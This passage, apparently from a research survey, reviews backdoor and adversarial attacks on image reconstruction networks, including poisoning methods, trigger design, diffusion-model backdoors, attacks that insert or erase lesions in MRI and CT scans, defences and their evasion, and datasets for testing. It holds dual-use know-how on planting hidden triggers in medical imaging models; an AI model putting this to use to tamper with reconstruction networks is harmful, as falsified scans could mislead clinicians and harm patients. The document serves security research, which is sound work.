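
Small differences in these scores mean little. With the optimised trigger, the backdoored MPRNet denoiser scored 0.9151 on clean photographs, while the clean model scored 0.9081. A backdoor should not improve denoising, so the gap of 0.007 probably reflects chance in training. The results include no error ranges, and the super-resolution scores come from Set14, which has 14 photographs. The optimised trigger's loss of 0.0026 on the ESRGAN denoiser is therefore too small to interpret, but the patch's loss of 0.41 is large enough.

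### What the scores leave out

The combined score, which adds clean performance to attack effect, can favour the more noticeable attack. In super-resolution with DPIR and PCGrad, fixed noise scored 0.7966 on clean inputs and 0.9938 on triggered ones, for a total of 1.7904. The reflection scored 0.8218 and 0.9143, for a total of 1.7361. Fixed noise has the higher total, but it lowered clean performance from the clean model's 0.8381 by two and a half times as much as the reflection did.

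Jiang and colleagues also tested whether further training would remove the backdoor. They retrained all five denoisers for up to 50 passes on a set of clean photographs one-tenth the size of the original training set. The attack effect never fell below 0.9978. This is expected because clean photographs do not contain the trigger, so the retraining loss does not penalise the network's response to it. The result agrees with the earlier *BadNets* finding on traffic signs and extends it to networks that output images.

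In the attack on classifiers, the backdoored denoiser adds a faint pattern that makes a separate classifier fail. Success rates ranged from 72% to 86%. Against the ResNet50 classifier, the rate was 72.5% to 72.8% with all five denoisers. The choice of denoiser therefore made almost no difference, and this rate mostly measures how well a pattern designed for one classifier works on another.

Adversarial training, in which a classifier also learns from deliberately perturbed images, reduced the success rates to between 36% and 46% but also lowered the classifiers' accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points. The same attack made object detectors report nonexistent objects in 68% to 87% of cases, or 45% to 60% after adversarial training. The medical equivalent would be software that marks lesions in a healthy scan.

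The paper gives no result for triggered photographs passed through a clean denoiser. This gap is not serious for the bug picture, because the backdoored ESRGAN denoiser produced the bug with an SSIM of 0.97 in response to a plain patch that nobody designed to fool a network. Backdoor training must therefore have caused nearly all of the effect.

The gap matters more for the classifiers because part of the optimised trigger might survive a clean denoiser and change the classifier's answer without the backdoor. Ordinary denoising errors would also change some answers even without a trigger. Until somebody measures both effects, the 36% to 46% is an upper limit on what the backdoor contributed in those tests.

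### An earlier attack on face sketches

Jiang and colleagues describe their attack as the first on image-to-image networks, but Taneja and colleagues had attacked reconstruction networks in 2022. In *Backdoor Attack against Face Sketch Synthesis* (2023), Zhang and Ye attacked a network that turns photographs of faces into pencil sketches.

The attack altered only the training data. Each poisoned pair had a white square in the middle of the photograph and a sketch with the dark strokes erased, which removed most of the hair and beard. The target output was therefore a damaged version of the correct answer and differed from person to person. In that respect, it is closer to an erased lesion than the bug picture is.

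Zhang and Ye scored the sketches with FSIM, which compares low-level features such as edges. On one dataset, the deliberately damaged sketches scored 68.2%, and sketches from three ordinary networks scored 69.4% to 72.8%. Zhang and Ye emphasise this small difference as evidence that a quality score could miss the attack. The gap was wider on a second dataset, where the damaged sketches scored 60.5% and the ordinary ones 66.2% to 70.8%. The backdoored network's own outputs on that dataset scored about 71% without the trigger and 58% to 59% with it, a drop that is easy to detect if an undamaged sketch is available for comparison.

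The white square failed on some brightly lit faces and some grey photographs, where it stood out less. Poisoning 5% of the pairs also failed on two small collections of faces, which Zhang and Ye attribute to having fewer than ten poisoned examples. Medical datasets can be small too, so a study should report the number of poisoned scans as well as the rate.

### BadSR and disguised target images

BadSR, the data-only attack by Guo and colleagues, hides features of the target in the reference images, but imperfectly. The poisoned reference images had a PSNR of 28.97 dB and an SSIM of 0.69 against the originals. These scores are far better than the 5.25 dB and 0.10 for an undisguised target, but they hardly justify calling the images "almost identical". An SSIM of 0.69 may mean visible loss of structure, so an attentive curator might notice the changes.

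When the researchers allowed changes four times as large, the attack success rate rose only from 85.7% to 88.9%. The poisoned references were also less well disguised, with their SSIM falling to 0.34.

Guo and colleagues say that BadSR cannot produce the complete target image, only a photograph with some of the target's features. Their success rate is how often a classifier they trained to recognise those features found them, so it measures something different from the SSIM scores in the earlier attack. The rate was between 80.9% and 90.1% across five networks and three test sets.

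The classifier was right 92.42% of the time, so its errors affect the measured success rate. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, the measured success rate would be 7.6% for an attack that never worked and 92.4% for one that always did. The reported range would then correspond to true rates of about 86% to 97%. The paper does not report how the errors were divided. All 15 of its "no trigger" entries are exactly 0.00%, which is surprising for a classifier with this error rate, and it does not explain what was tested there.

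The choice of trigger mattered less than in the image-to-image study, and the ranking changed. Averaged over the 15 tests, the BadSR trigger succeeded 86.3% of the time, a plain patch 84.7%, and the optimised perturbation from Jiang and colleagues 74.1%. In most tests, the perturbation also harmed clean performance more than the patch did. Jiang is an author of both papers, so a difference between research groups does not explain the reversal. The attacks differ in their targets, their measures of success and the attacker's control over training. The best trigger in one setting may therefore be a poor choice in another, and a test of MRI networks should include several triggers.

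Guo and colleagues also compared poisoning randomly chosen photographs with poisoning those that would change a network's weights most. These results are for one network, LIIF:

| Poisoning rate | ASR, random choice | ASR, selected photographs | Clean SSIM, random choice | Clean SSIM, selected photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.35% | 68.42% | 0.8534 | 0.8185 |
| 10% | 80.10% | 85.73% | 0.8234 | 0.8122 |
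| 20% | 88.45% | 91.02% | 0.8087 | 0.7994 |
| 30% | 90.22% | 91.92% | 0.7715 | 0.7642 |

Selecting which photographs to poison helped most when few were poisoned. It raised the success rate by 18 percentage points when 5% were poisoned, but by less than 2 when 30% were. A study that poisons scans at random could therefore underestimate an attacker who chooses them carefully. The value of 0.8534 in the table looks wrong, or at least unexplained, because it is well above the clean model's SSIM of 0.8216 on the same test set.

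In the main tests, at a poisoning rate of 10%, the backdoor lowered clean PSNR by only 0.05 to 0.19 dB. But classifiers were 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points less accurate on clean photographs from the backdoored networks than on those from clean networks. The classifiers were tested on a different set of photographs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a hospital should check a new reconstruction network with its downstream models as well as with PSNR.

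On triggered photographs, the classifiers failed in 67% to 79% of cases and object detectors in 62% to 70%.

### A trigger in the transmission

The wireless attack by Wan and colleagues places the trigger in the radio channel and leaves the photograph unaltered. An encoder network turns the photograph into a list of complex numbers z, the channel delivers Hz + n, and a decoder network rebuilds the picture. The fading trigger acts through H, which describes how the channel strengthens or weakens the signal, and the noise trigger acts through the noise n.

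This setup resembles a scanner more than the other photo experiments do, because the decoder receives complex numbers that a physical process has changed. But the attacker trains the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder can learn to send signals that help the backdoor. An MRI network has no trained encoder, because its signal comes from the patient's body.

The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on three sets of images. With 1% of the training data poisoned in both cases, the noise-level trigger succeeded every time and reproduced the target image at 34.1 dB, while a patch on the photograph succeeded 93.3% of the time and reached 20.3 dB. Wan and colleagues explain that noise affects every number the decoder receives, which makes the trigger easier to recognise.

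Some of the noise triggers were also very easy to learn. At −15 dB, the noise has about 32 times the power of the signal, and a scan that noisy would never reach a radiologist. A normal system could recover little of the photograph at that level anyway, so learning the backdoor conflicts very little with learning the clean task.

A more informative test used a system called ADJSCC, which Wan and colleagues trained to work normally at signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB and to output the target at −2 dB, just outside that range. The attack always succeeded, and clean PSNR was 36.45 dB, compared with 36.47 dB for the clean model. The CT equivalent would be a network that behaves normally at the usual doses and fails at a slightly lower one. This is an analogy, because they mention CT scans only as a possible target and did not test any.

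Fading triggers were harder to hide. On clean transmissions, the backdoored networks' PSNR was 3.4 to 5.9 dB lower than the clean model's, and a 5.9 dB drop means nearly four times the squared error. The paper nonetheless describes the quality as closely aligned with the clean model's. A classifier that labelled the rebuilt pictures lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, so the change was clear in PSNR but barely affected the downstream model. BadSR showed the opposite pattern, so a clean-performance test needs both PSNR and downstream accuracy.

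Wan and colleagues also ran a version of the control missing from the image-to-image study, feeding random noise into a clean decoder and a backdoored one. Above a certain noise level, the backdoored decoder produced the target image, while the clean one produced nothing recognisable. This is good evidence that the effect came from the backdoor. They propose the procedure as a detection method, but an attacker who expected it could train the network to resist it.

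### Backdoors in diffusion models

An equation can describe the staged noise that a diffusion model learns to remove. If x₀ is a training image and ε is random noise, the image at stage k is

xₖ = sₖx₀ + nₖε

where sₖ falls from 1 to about 0 and nₖ rises from 0 to about 1. The last stage, where generation starts, is almost pure noise.

One way to plant a backdoor is to teach the model a second noising process alongside the normal one. With target image z and trigger t, it could be

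xₖ = sₖz + (1 − sₖ)t + nₖε

To plant a backdoor in a diffusion model, an attacker can add a second forward process that starts at the target and ends at noise with the trigger added. A model that learns to reverse both this process and the ordinary one will generate ordinary images from ordinary noise and the target from noise containing the trigger. The early attacks BadDiffusion and TrojDiff both add a trigger to the starting noise.

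*BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences for diffusion models. It measures how well the model produces the attacker's target, how well it works without the trigger, and how much computing time and poisoned data the attack needs. It uses the mean squared error between output and target for attacks with a fixed target image, and FID for performance without the trigger. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

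With 10% of the training images poisoned, BadDiffusion had an error of 0.02 and an FID of 18.2. An attack with an invisible trigger did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.095 and an FID of 58.2.

The results more relevant to medicine come from attacks meant to change one thing in a picture and leave the rest intact. In these tests, the model generates pictures from text, and the trigger is in the text. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, yes-or-no questions about each picture. Some questions checked whether the attacker's change appeared, and others checked whether the picture still showed everything else in the description.

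| Attack | Attacker's change | Change present | Rest of the description preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | Replace a dog with a cat | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit | Replace a dog with a cat | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| BadT2I | Replace a dog with a cat | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| BadT2I | Add a small picture in one corner | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| BadT2I | Make the picture black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% |

None of the attacks that replaced the dog did well on both measures, but BadT2I did well when its change did not conflict with the description. Lin and colleagues conclude that changes without such a conflict may be easier to plant. By analogy, replacing a lesion with healthy tissue could be harder than adding a mark to an empty part of a scan. The analogy is loose because a picture can match its description without being accurate, and GPT-4o's questions would not catch a small error in anatomy.

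Two obstacles would make these backdoors harder to use in reconstruction. First, the reconstruction software normally generates the starting noise itself, so an attacker would need access to the software to put a trigger in that noise, and altering the patient's scan would not be enough. If the software instead started from a noisy version of a rough first image, a pattern in the raw data might reach the model. Second, the software repeatedly corrects the image towards the raw data, which would pull the output away from any target that contradicts the measurements.

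Lin and colleagues' benchmark covers only models that generate images from noise or text. The benchmark does not test a backdoored diffusion prior inside an MRI or CT reconstruction, and it is uncertain whether anyone has.

### A statistical theory of constant triggers

In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2024) asked what makes a trigger work. In their basic setting, a classifier sorts inputs into two classes. An attacker picks a random fraction p of the training examples, adds the same trigger t to each and labels them all as class 0. The attack succeeds if the poisoned model's errors on clean and triggered inputs are both of the same order as a clean model's errors on clean inputs.

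The main result limits those errors. For a loss that measures absolute error, the limits are

error on clean inputs ≤ (r + C·h) / (1 − p)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (r + C·h) / p

Here r is the model's error on the poisoned mixture it trained on, and C is a constant that depends on the loss. The quantity h measures how easily clean data could be confused with triggered data. It is the probability that a clean input's distance from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction, is more than a quarter of the trigger's length. The result also requires the trigger to be long enough compared with the gap between the two class averages in that direction.

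The limit on triggered error depends heavily on the trigger's direction. Suppose p is 5%, C is 1, r is negligible and the trigger has length 8. If clean data are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in that direction, h is the chance of falling more than two standard deviations from the average, or 4.55%. The limit is then 0.0455/0.05, or 91%, which guarantees almost nothing. If the standard deviation is 0.5, h is the chance of falling more than four standard deviations from the average, about 0.006%, and the limit drops to 0.13%.

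The best trigger of a given size therefore points in the direction where clean data become rare fastest, and in any given direction a larger trigger is better. Too high a poisoning rate can harm performance on clean data, while too low a rate can leave the backdoor unreliable. Wang and colleagues also show that if clean data do not vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can be arbitrarily small.

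That last case could arise in MRI. With a fixed sampling pattern, every zero-filled scan has exactly zero at the k-space positions the scanner skipped, so the data do not vary there. In theory, even a tiny value at one of those positions could act as a trigger. Software could block this trigger by resetting the skipped positions to zero before reconstruction.

The theory takes r as given, which is a serious limitation for reconstruction. A fixed noise trigger cut the ESRGAN denoiser's clean SSIM from 0.91 to 0.59, although the theory implies that fixed noise should be an excellent trigger. In a photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, the pattern's Euclidean length is 128 times its typical change to one pixel, and ordinary noise almost never lines up with it. The most likely explanation for the drop is that the network could not learn both tasks well, which would make r large however distinctive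 the trigger was.

Several other assumptions fit reconstruction poorly. The theory requires that, at least far from the class average, clean data become steadily rarer with distance in every direction, whereas scans of different organs or from different machines may form separate clusters. It also assumes that the attacker cannot influence training, so it does not describe a malicious supplier. Wang and colleagues extend their analysis to generative models, but the trigger is still the same for every input. The basic limits also assume one target label for all triggered inputs, while an attack that erases lesions needs a different target image for each patient.

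## What small input changes do to reconstruction networks without a backdoor

Researchers have made reconstruction networks without a backdoor invent or blur structures by changing the raw data so slightly that a zero-filled image made from it looks the same. This complicates any claim about a backdoor, because a trigger is also a change to the input. If a trigger produces a false lesion in 80% of scans on a backdoored network and in 30% on a clean one, the backdoor accounts for only the 50-percentage-point difference.

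### Inserting false details into fastMRI scans

Buğday and colleagues used fastMRI scans of knees and brains with two networks that others had already trained: U-Net, which cleans up a zero-filled image, and E2E-VarNet, an unrolled network. For each scan, they drew a short white line in the centre of the normal reconstruction F(y) to make the target z. They then searched for a change δ to the k-space data that minimises

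mean_in [F(y + δ) − z]² + mean_out [F(y + δ) − F(y)]²

The first average covers the pixels in the marked region, and the second covers all the others. The search altered only the real part of each complex k-space value and could not change any value by more than 0.000001.

That limit means little without the scale of the data, so the similarity of the images before and after the change is a better guide:

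| Network and scans | PSNR of zero-filled images | PSNR of reconstructions | SSIM of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 0.98 |

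The zero-filled images barely changed, but most of the reconstructions changed a great deal, some by more than the added line can explain. A line that covers 40 pixels of a 320-by-320 image and is brighter than the tissue under it by half the peak value would, on its own, give a PSNR of about 40 dB. The 26.0 dB for U-Net on brain scans therefore suggests damage well beyond the line. Buğday and colleagues also saw such damage in the images, especially in multi-coil knee scans, where the shape of the joint often changed. They judged the distortions biologically plausible, but they did not ask radiologists to read the images.

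The paper also does not report an attack success rate. It treats the final value of the objective, almost always around 0.00000001 or less, as a sign of success. But if pixel values are around 0.0001, which the tiny limit on δ makes plausible, a network that failed to draw the line at all could have an error that small. The experiment is strong evidence that small changes can disturb these networks, but weaker evidence that an attacker can reliably insert a chosen detail.

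Comparing the networks' images with total-variation images using ordinary quality scores did not reliably reveal the false details. SSIM had an unusual peak near 0.1 for U-Net on brain scans, but not for the other scans or for E2E-VarNet. Learned and classical images of the same scan differ in texture everywhere, which can easily hide a short line. The researchers did not train a detector because they expected attackers to adapt to it.

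### Attacks on diagnosed regions

In an earlier experiment, *Adversarial Robustness of MR Image Reconstruction under Realistic Perturbations*, Morshuis, Gatidis and colleagues (2022) used fastMRI knee scans with published boxes marking real abnormalities. In an untargeted attack, they searched for k-space noise that changed the contents of a box as much as possible, while keeping the noise within 2.5% of the strength of each coil's signal.

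In one scan at eightfold acceleration, the fully sampled image showed a mild sprain of the anterior cruciate ligament. With 2% noise, the U-Net image made the ligament look thick and swollen, as in an acute injury, while the E2E-VarNet image could have suggested an old tear. In another scan, the noise made a ruptured ligament look more uniform, so a reader might have missed the rupture. A senior radiologist helped interpret these examples, but they do not show how often a diagnosis would change.

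Noise computed to disturb the whole image had much less effect on the same ligament. This may explain why Genzel, Macdonald and März had earlier found diagnostically relevant regions largely unaffected. The search by Morshuis and colleagues also used the fully sampled image, which an attacker would not have for an accelerated scan. Buğday and colleagues needed only the network's normal output instead.

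E2E-VarNet gave better images than U-Net throughout, but as the noise increased, its SSIM fell about as fast as U-Net's, even though E2E-VarNet repeatedly compares its image with the raw data. Morshuis and colleagues had to use reduced versions of both networks and left tests of the full-size ones to future work.

Small changes in the patient's position can also affect a reconstruction. In tests with rotations of up to five degrees in either direction, a rotation of 4.9 degrees made the ligament fuzzy in one U-Net reconstruction, although it had a negligible effect on the fully sampled image. A network without a backdoor may therefore already respond to patient position, which an attacker could use as a trigger.

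### Classical methods can fail too

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked methods that contain no neural network. They computed a perturbation against CG-SENSE, which fits an image to the data from several coils by repeated least-squares steps. The perturbation changed each pixel of the zero-filled image by at most 1/255 of the peak, but CG-SENSE visibly failed. GRAPPA, which fills in missing k-space values from their neighbours, and multi-coil compressed sensing also visibly failed, although the perturbation was designed only for CG-SENSE.

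This sensitivity comes from the forward operator A. Suppose A shrinks one pattern in the image to a hundredth of its strength. To recover that pattern, a method has to multiply the matching part of the data by 100, so a change of 0.001 in that part becomes a change of 0.1 in the image. Any method that fits the data closely will amplify small changes in this way unless its prior assumptions suppress the pattern.

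Zhang and colleagues then passed an attack through separate parts of an unrolled network. One pass through the data-consistency step visibly damaged the image, while one pass through the trained part caused no visible change. Data consistency can therefore amplify a small measurement error, even though it can also limit the false detail a network adds. They showed example images rather than scores over a test set.

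Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, explain that earlier comparisons favoured classical methods because they tested compressed sensing with perturbations computed for a network, which did it little harm. When the researchers computed perturbations separately for each method on ten knee images, compressed sensing also failed, and the perturbations designed for it had only a mild effect on U-Net. Darestani and colleagues do not rank the methods, because a search that finds a damaging perturbation may still have missed the worst one.

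In CT, small input changes degraded a learned network's images far more than those from filtered back-projection. Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, altered simulated chest sinograms by at most 1% of their intensity range. Average PSNR fell from 30.4 to 25.2 dB for filtered back-projection, and from 35.7 to 9.5 dB for learned primal-dual, an unrolled network that had produced the best images from unaltered sinograms.

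Gandikota and colleagues also targeted individual lung nodules. With both classical and learned reconstruction, their attacks almost always changed whether a classifier labelled a nodule malignant, and hardly altered the rest of the image. The images fitted the original and altered sinograms almost equally well, so a data-consistency check would not have flagged them. However, the attacks used a classifier to find the input changes, and the changed labels appear to come from that same classifier, so they are weak evidence about what a radiologist would conclude.

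### Cyclic measurement consistency

Saberi, Zhang and Akçakaya (2025), in *Training-Free Adversarial Robustness in Computational MRI*, propose a defence that leaves the network's weights unchanged. Saberi and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It tests whether the network can recover the original measurements from its own image:

1. Reconstruct the patient's k-space data as usual.
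2. Simulate a new scan of that image, with the same acceleration but a different sampling pattern, and add a little noise.
3. Reconstruct the simulated data with the same network.
4. Calculate the k-space values of this second image at the positions the real scanner measured, and compare them with the real data.

Take a k-space of eight lines, of which the scanner measured lines 1 and 5. The network fills in the other six. The check then treats its values for lines 2 and 6 as if they were measurements and has the network predict lines 1 and 5. (In practice, every pattern also keeps the central lines.)

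On a clean scan, the second reconstruction's predictions for lines 1 and 5 should roughly match the real data. On an attacked scan, the data-consistency steps keep lines 1 and 5 close to their measured values, so most of the damage ends up in the skipped lines. Saberi and colleagues confirmed this pattern on knee scans. The second reconstruction starts from these damaged lines, so it predicts lines 1 and 5 incorrectly.

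To repair the image, the defence searches for a small correction r to the input that makes the mismatch as small as possible:

minimise over r: the average of ‖(y + r) − A·F(A′F(y + r))‖

Here A′ is the simulated scan, and the average covers several sampling patterns. At fourfold acceleration, Saberi and colleagues used three patterns, each shifted by one line. The table shows average scores for unrolled networks before and after the correction.

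| Network | PSNR under attack | PSNR after correction | SSIM under attack | SSIM after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | 16.3 dB | 35.1 dB | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Recurrent Inference Machine | 19.6 dB | 34.8 dB | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Recurrent VarNet | 22.3 dB | 29.2 dB | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| E2E-VarNet | 24.2 dB | 29.5 dB | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| XPDNet | 25.5 dB | 29.4 dB | 0.67 | 0.80 |

Every network improved, though three stayed below 30 dB. For MoDL on the same knee scans, retraining the network on attacked examples gave 34.0 dB, and adding the correction raised this to 36.6 dB. When the defender did not know the size or type of the attack, the correction alone still reached 34.7 dB. However, the correction takes 6.8 minutes, compared with about two seconds for the retrained network.

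The defence also worked against 25 artificial spikes in k-space, which imitate electrical interference in the scanner. The spikes left the zero-filled image looking normal but disrupted MoDL's output. The correction brought the average PSNR to 33.2 dB. The researchers optimised the strength of the spikes to degrade the output, so ordinary interference may degrade it less.

Saberi and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence, including the noise it would add. The attacker looked for a perturbation that both damaged the image and left a large mismatch after the correction. When the defence stopped after ten steps, the PSNR fell to 29.5 dB. When the defence ran until it stopped improving, the strongest version of the attack lowered the PSNR only from 34.7 to 34.0 dB on 75 knee images.

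That is a demanding test, but it leaves out an attacker who looks for a false image with a *small* mismatch, which the correction would leave largely unchanged. Saberi and colleagues argue that an image can pass the check only if the network has filled in the skipped lines well. This argument is convincing for scrambled images, but less so for a false image coherent enough for the network to reproduce from any sampling pattern, which a backdoor could be trained to produce.

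### Would the check find a backdoor?

There appears to be no published test of this check on a backdoored network, so the answer has to come from reasoning. Saberi and colleagues describe a detector that compares two errors. The first, e₁, is the data-consistency residual of the usual reconstruction. The other measures how badly the second reconstruction fits the same data:

e₂ = ‖y − A·F(A′F(y))‖ / ‖y‖

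The detection method reports an attack when e₂ − e₁ exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets for each dataset. In tests, this difference clearly separated attacked knee and brain scans from clean ones.

Suppose a backdoored network outputs a picture of a bug. The picture does not match the patient's data, so e₁ is large. If the simulated scan does not carry the trigger, the network may reconstruct the bug as it would any ordinary image, and e₂ will be about as large as e₁. Their difference is then close to zero, so the detector does not flag the attack. A defender would catch it by checking e₁ alone.

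A small false lesion is harder to find. With a strict data-consistency step, e₁ stays small. The second reconstruction may retain the lesion as if it were real anatomy, so its predictions for the measured lines would include a contribution from the lesion that the real data lack. The resulting mismatch is small. The 8-by-8-pixel lesion in the earlier PSNR example changes the squared error of the whole image by only about 4%. This figure is a rough guide because the detector measures only part of k-space, but a score for the whole scan could easily miss the lesion.

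The correction might still disable a trigger by accident if the trigger depends on exact values that r happens to change, but it is unlikely to do so by design. On clean scans, the search effectively finishes after one step because there is almost no mismatch to reduce. A coherent false image could have just as little mismatch.

The check uses the supplier's own network for both reconstructions, so a malicious supplier could include the mismatch in the training loss to keep it low on triggered scans. The method also relies on a data-consistency step, so it does not naturally extend to a clean-up network such as U-Net. It is most likely to detect a carelessly designed backdoor whose false image changes with the sampling pattern. Testing the detector on triggered scans would take little compute, since it needs only two reconstructions per scan.

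### What a backdoor adds

Clean networks can also be vulnerable to a single perturbation that works across patients, much like a fixed backdoor trigger. Gandikota and colleagues computed one such perturbation from 100 CT scans and added it to 100 others. At 1% of the intensity range, it lowered the average PSNR of learned primal-dual from 35.9 to 7.9 dB on the new scans. This transfer between scans is expected for a linear method like filtered back-projection, because the same pattern adds the same error to every image.

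*Improving Robustness of Deep-Learning-Based Image Reconstruction* (2020) points out that a perturbation shared by all inputs need not be the worst one for any of them. Yet on the scans used to compute it, Gandikota and colleagues' shared pattern did more damage than the patterns they computed for each scan, leaving learned primal-dual at 7.2 dB, compared with 9.5 dB for the individual patterns. The worst pattern for a scan should do at least as much damage as a shared one, so their individual searches probably stopped too early. A backdoor study that compares its trigger with the result of a weak search would overstate what the backdoor adds, even if both have the same size limit.

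The shared CT pattern only ruins images, though. None of these experiments used one pattern to make a clean network add a chosen false lesion to many patients' scans. A backdoor could in principle do that, because training can make the network produce a chosen output when the input contains the trigger.

With a backdoor, the attacker also does the difficult work before the scan, whereas Buğday and colleagues needed 150 rounds of computation for each scan. A shared perturbation can also be prepared in advance, but its shape depends on the network's existing weaknesses. The designer of a backdoor can instead choose a trigger and train the network to respond to it. The trigger could even be a condition of the scan. Wan and colleagues tested this idea in a wireless system, but nobody has tested it in MRI or CT.

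| | Perturbation for one patient | Perturbation shared by all patients | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before deployment | None to training; a copy of the network helps | None to training; a copy of the network and sample scans | Must alter the training data, the training process or the weights |
| Needed at the scan | The patient's raw data, computation and write access | A stored pattern and write access | A stored pattern and write access, or possibly just an acquisition condition |
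| Freedom to choose the trigger | Little; the search determines it | Little; the search determines it | Considerable, within what the network can learn |
| False output shown so far | Drawn lines and altered ligaments in MRI, altered nodules in CT | General damage in CT | A chosen picture in experiments on photographs |
| If the hospital replaces the network | The attacker can compute a new perturbation | The old pattern may still work, since Gandikota and colleagues found some transfer between methods | The backdoor is gone unless the new network has it too |

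To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs access before the network is deployed. The attacker also has to choose the trigger and the false output in advance, and the altered weights remain as evidence for an investigator to examine. A test-time perturbation leaves the network unchanged. A backdoor may therefore add little for an intruder who already has a copy of the network and can rewrite a patient's k-space data. It is far more useful to a supplier who can tamper with the network but will never see the patient's scan.

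## Public datasets and reconstruction architectures

A convincing test of a reconstruction backdoor needs real raw data, because the trigger is inserted there. It also needs marked lesions, because whole-image scores can miss a small false lesion, and enough patients to keep the training and test groups separate. Public MRI datasets come close to meeting all three requirements. In CT, researchers mostly have to choose between a large dataset with simulated sinograms and a smaller one with real sinograms.

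### MRI datasets

The usual starting point is the fastMRI dataset. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) described raw data from 1,594 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans. The scans are fully sampled, so a researcher can delete k-space lines to imitate a faster scan and still have a complete reference. NYU Langone's *fastMRI Dataset* page now also offers 312 prostate and 300 breast examinations.

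*fastMRI+, Clinical pathology annotations for knee and brain fully sampled magnetic resonance imaging data* (Zhao, Yaman and colleagues, 2022) provides the lesion labels. One radiologist drew 16,154 boxes around abnormalities in 1,172 knee scans, and another drew 7,570 boxes in 1,001 brain scans. Meniscal tears are common enough for a backdoor study. *KneePreM* (2026), a study of knee MRI classifiers, reports 663 scans with a tear, so an attacker could add a false one to the other 509. Other findings are too rare to give a reliable attack success rate. Only 10 knee scans have a soft-tissue lesion, and 32 brain scans have a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain.

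Nobody repeated the readings, so some labels are probably wrong. A real tear that the radiologist missed could be mistaken for one the network added. The boxes also include some healthy tissue. If a lesion fills half of its box and the rest of the box is unchanged, the mean squared error over the box is half that over the lesion, which makes the reconstruction look 3 dB better.

More fundamentally, the raw fastMRI knee data cover only one viewing direction. According to Zbontar and colleagues, a knee examination typically has five series of images from three directions. A backdoor that erased a tear from one series would leave it visible in the others unless the trigger worked there too. Tests on the raw data therefore cannot show whether a radiologist with the whole examination would still miss the tear.

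Access to fastMRI is free but restricted. NYU Langone allows only internal research and education, and forbids users from sharing the data or derived files without permission. AWS's *NYU Langone & FAIR FastMRI Dataset* page lists an MIT licence, which would normally allow redistribution, but it also describes access as controlled. Following NYU's agreement is safer. A backdoor study should therefore not publish a poisoned copy of fastMRI, but it could list the altered files and describe the changes so others can repeat them on their own copies.

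*SKM-TEA*, by Desai, Schmidt and colleagues, has fewer patients but more detailed labels. It contains 155 knee scans collected at Stanford, with three-dimensional boxes for 16 types of abnormality and outlines of cartilage and meniscus. It also includes fixed sampling masks, so different groups can test on identical undersampled data. Stanford AIMI's *SKM-TEA Knee MRI* page still offers the dataset for download, and Hugging Face's *SKM-TEA Sample Data* page lists the licence as a Stanford research-use agreement.

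The SKM-TEA test set consists of the 36 patients who later had keyhole surgery, so it contains many serious abnormalities but differs from the training set. With 36 patients, each success or failure changes the attack success rate by almost 3 percentage points.

Calgary-Campinas offers raw data from 167 brain scans of presumably healthy adults. It suits tests of attacks that insert false lesions, since any lesion in the output is suspect, but it has no real lesions for testing attacks that erase them. *MosaicMRI* (2026) is a newer raw-data collection for joints and muscles, published with its own benchmark.

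### CT datasets

Leuschner and colleagues published LoDoPaB-CT in 2021, with more than 40,000 chest slices from about 800 patients. They simulated its low-dose sinograms from reconstructed images in LIDC-IDRI, a public lung-cancer collection. LIDC-IDRI includes radiologists' marks of lung nodules, but LoDoPaB-CT does not, so a researcher who wants them has to match the slices to the original scans and allow for cropping.

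The Mayo Clinic's low-dose collection contains real projection data from 299 patients (99 head, 100 chest and 100 abdominal scans), along with the position and diagnosis of abnormal findings. Each patient was scanned once at the normal dose, and the Mayo team made the low-dose version by adding noise to the measured projections. The result is much closer to real data than a fully simulated sinogram. The collection is easy to confuse with the 2016 Mayo challenge data, an earlier release from which many denoising studies used only ten patients.

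Yang and colleagues used COVID-19 scans from one imaging centre in Iran for their raw-data attack, rather than either of these collections. The scans have a diagnosis for each case, which is enough to train a classifier but not to check whether a particular lesion disappeared.

| Dataset | Size and anatomy | Real raw data? | Lesions marked? | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastMRI with fastMRI+ | 1,594 knee and about 7,000 brain scans, plus prostate and breast | Yes | Boxes on 1,172 knee and 1,001 brain scans | Research and education only; no redistribution |
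| SKM-TEA | 155 knee scans | Partly; software filled in the rest | Boxes for 16 types of abnormality | Stanford research-use agreement |
| Calgary-Campinas | 167 raw brain scans | Yes, with some outer k-space left empty | No; healthy adults | Free for research |
| LoDoPaB-CT | Over 40,000 chest slices, about 800 patients | No | Only in the source collection | Creative Commons Attribution |
| Mayo low-dose CT | 299 head, chest and abdominal scans | Yes, with noise added for the low-dose version | Positions and diagnoses | Archive terms, stricter for head scans |
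| COVID-19 low-dose CT | 104 patients with COVID-19, 56 without | Origin of the sinograms unclear | Diagnosis only | Not stated by Yang and colleagues |

### Why splitting by slice spoils a test

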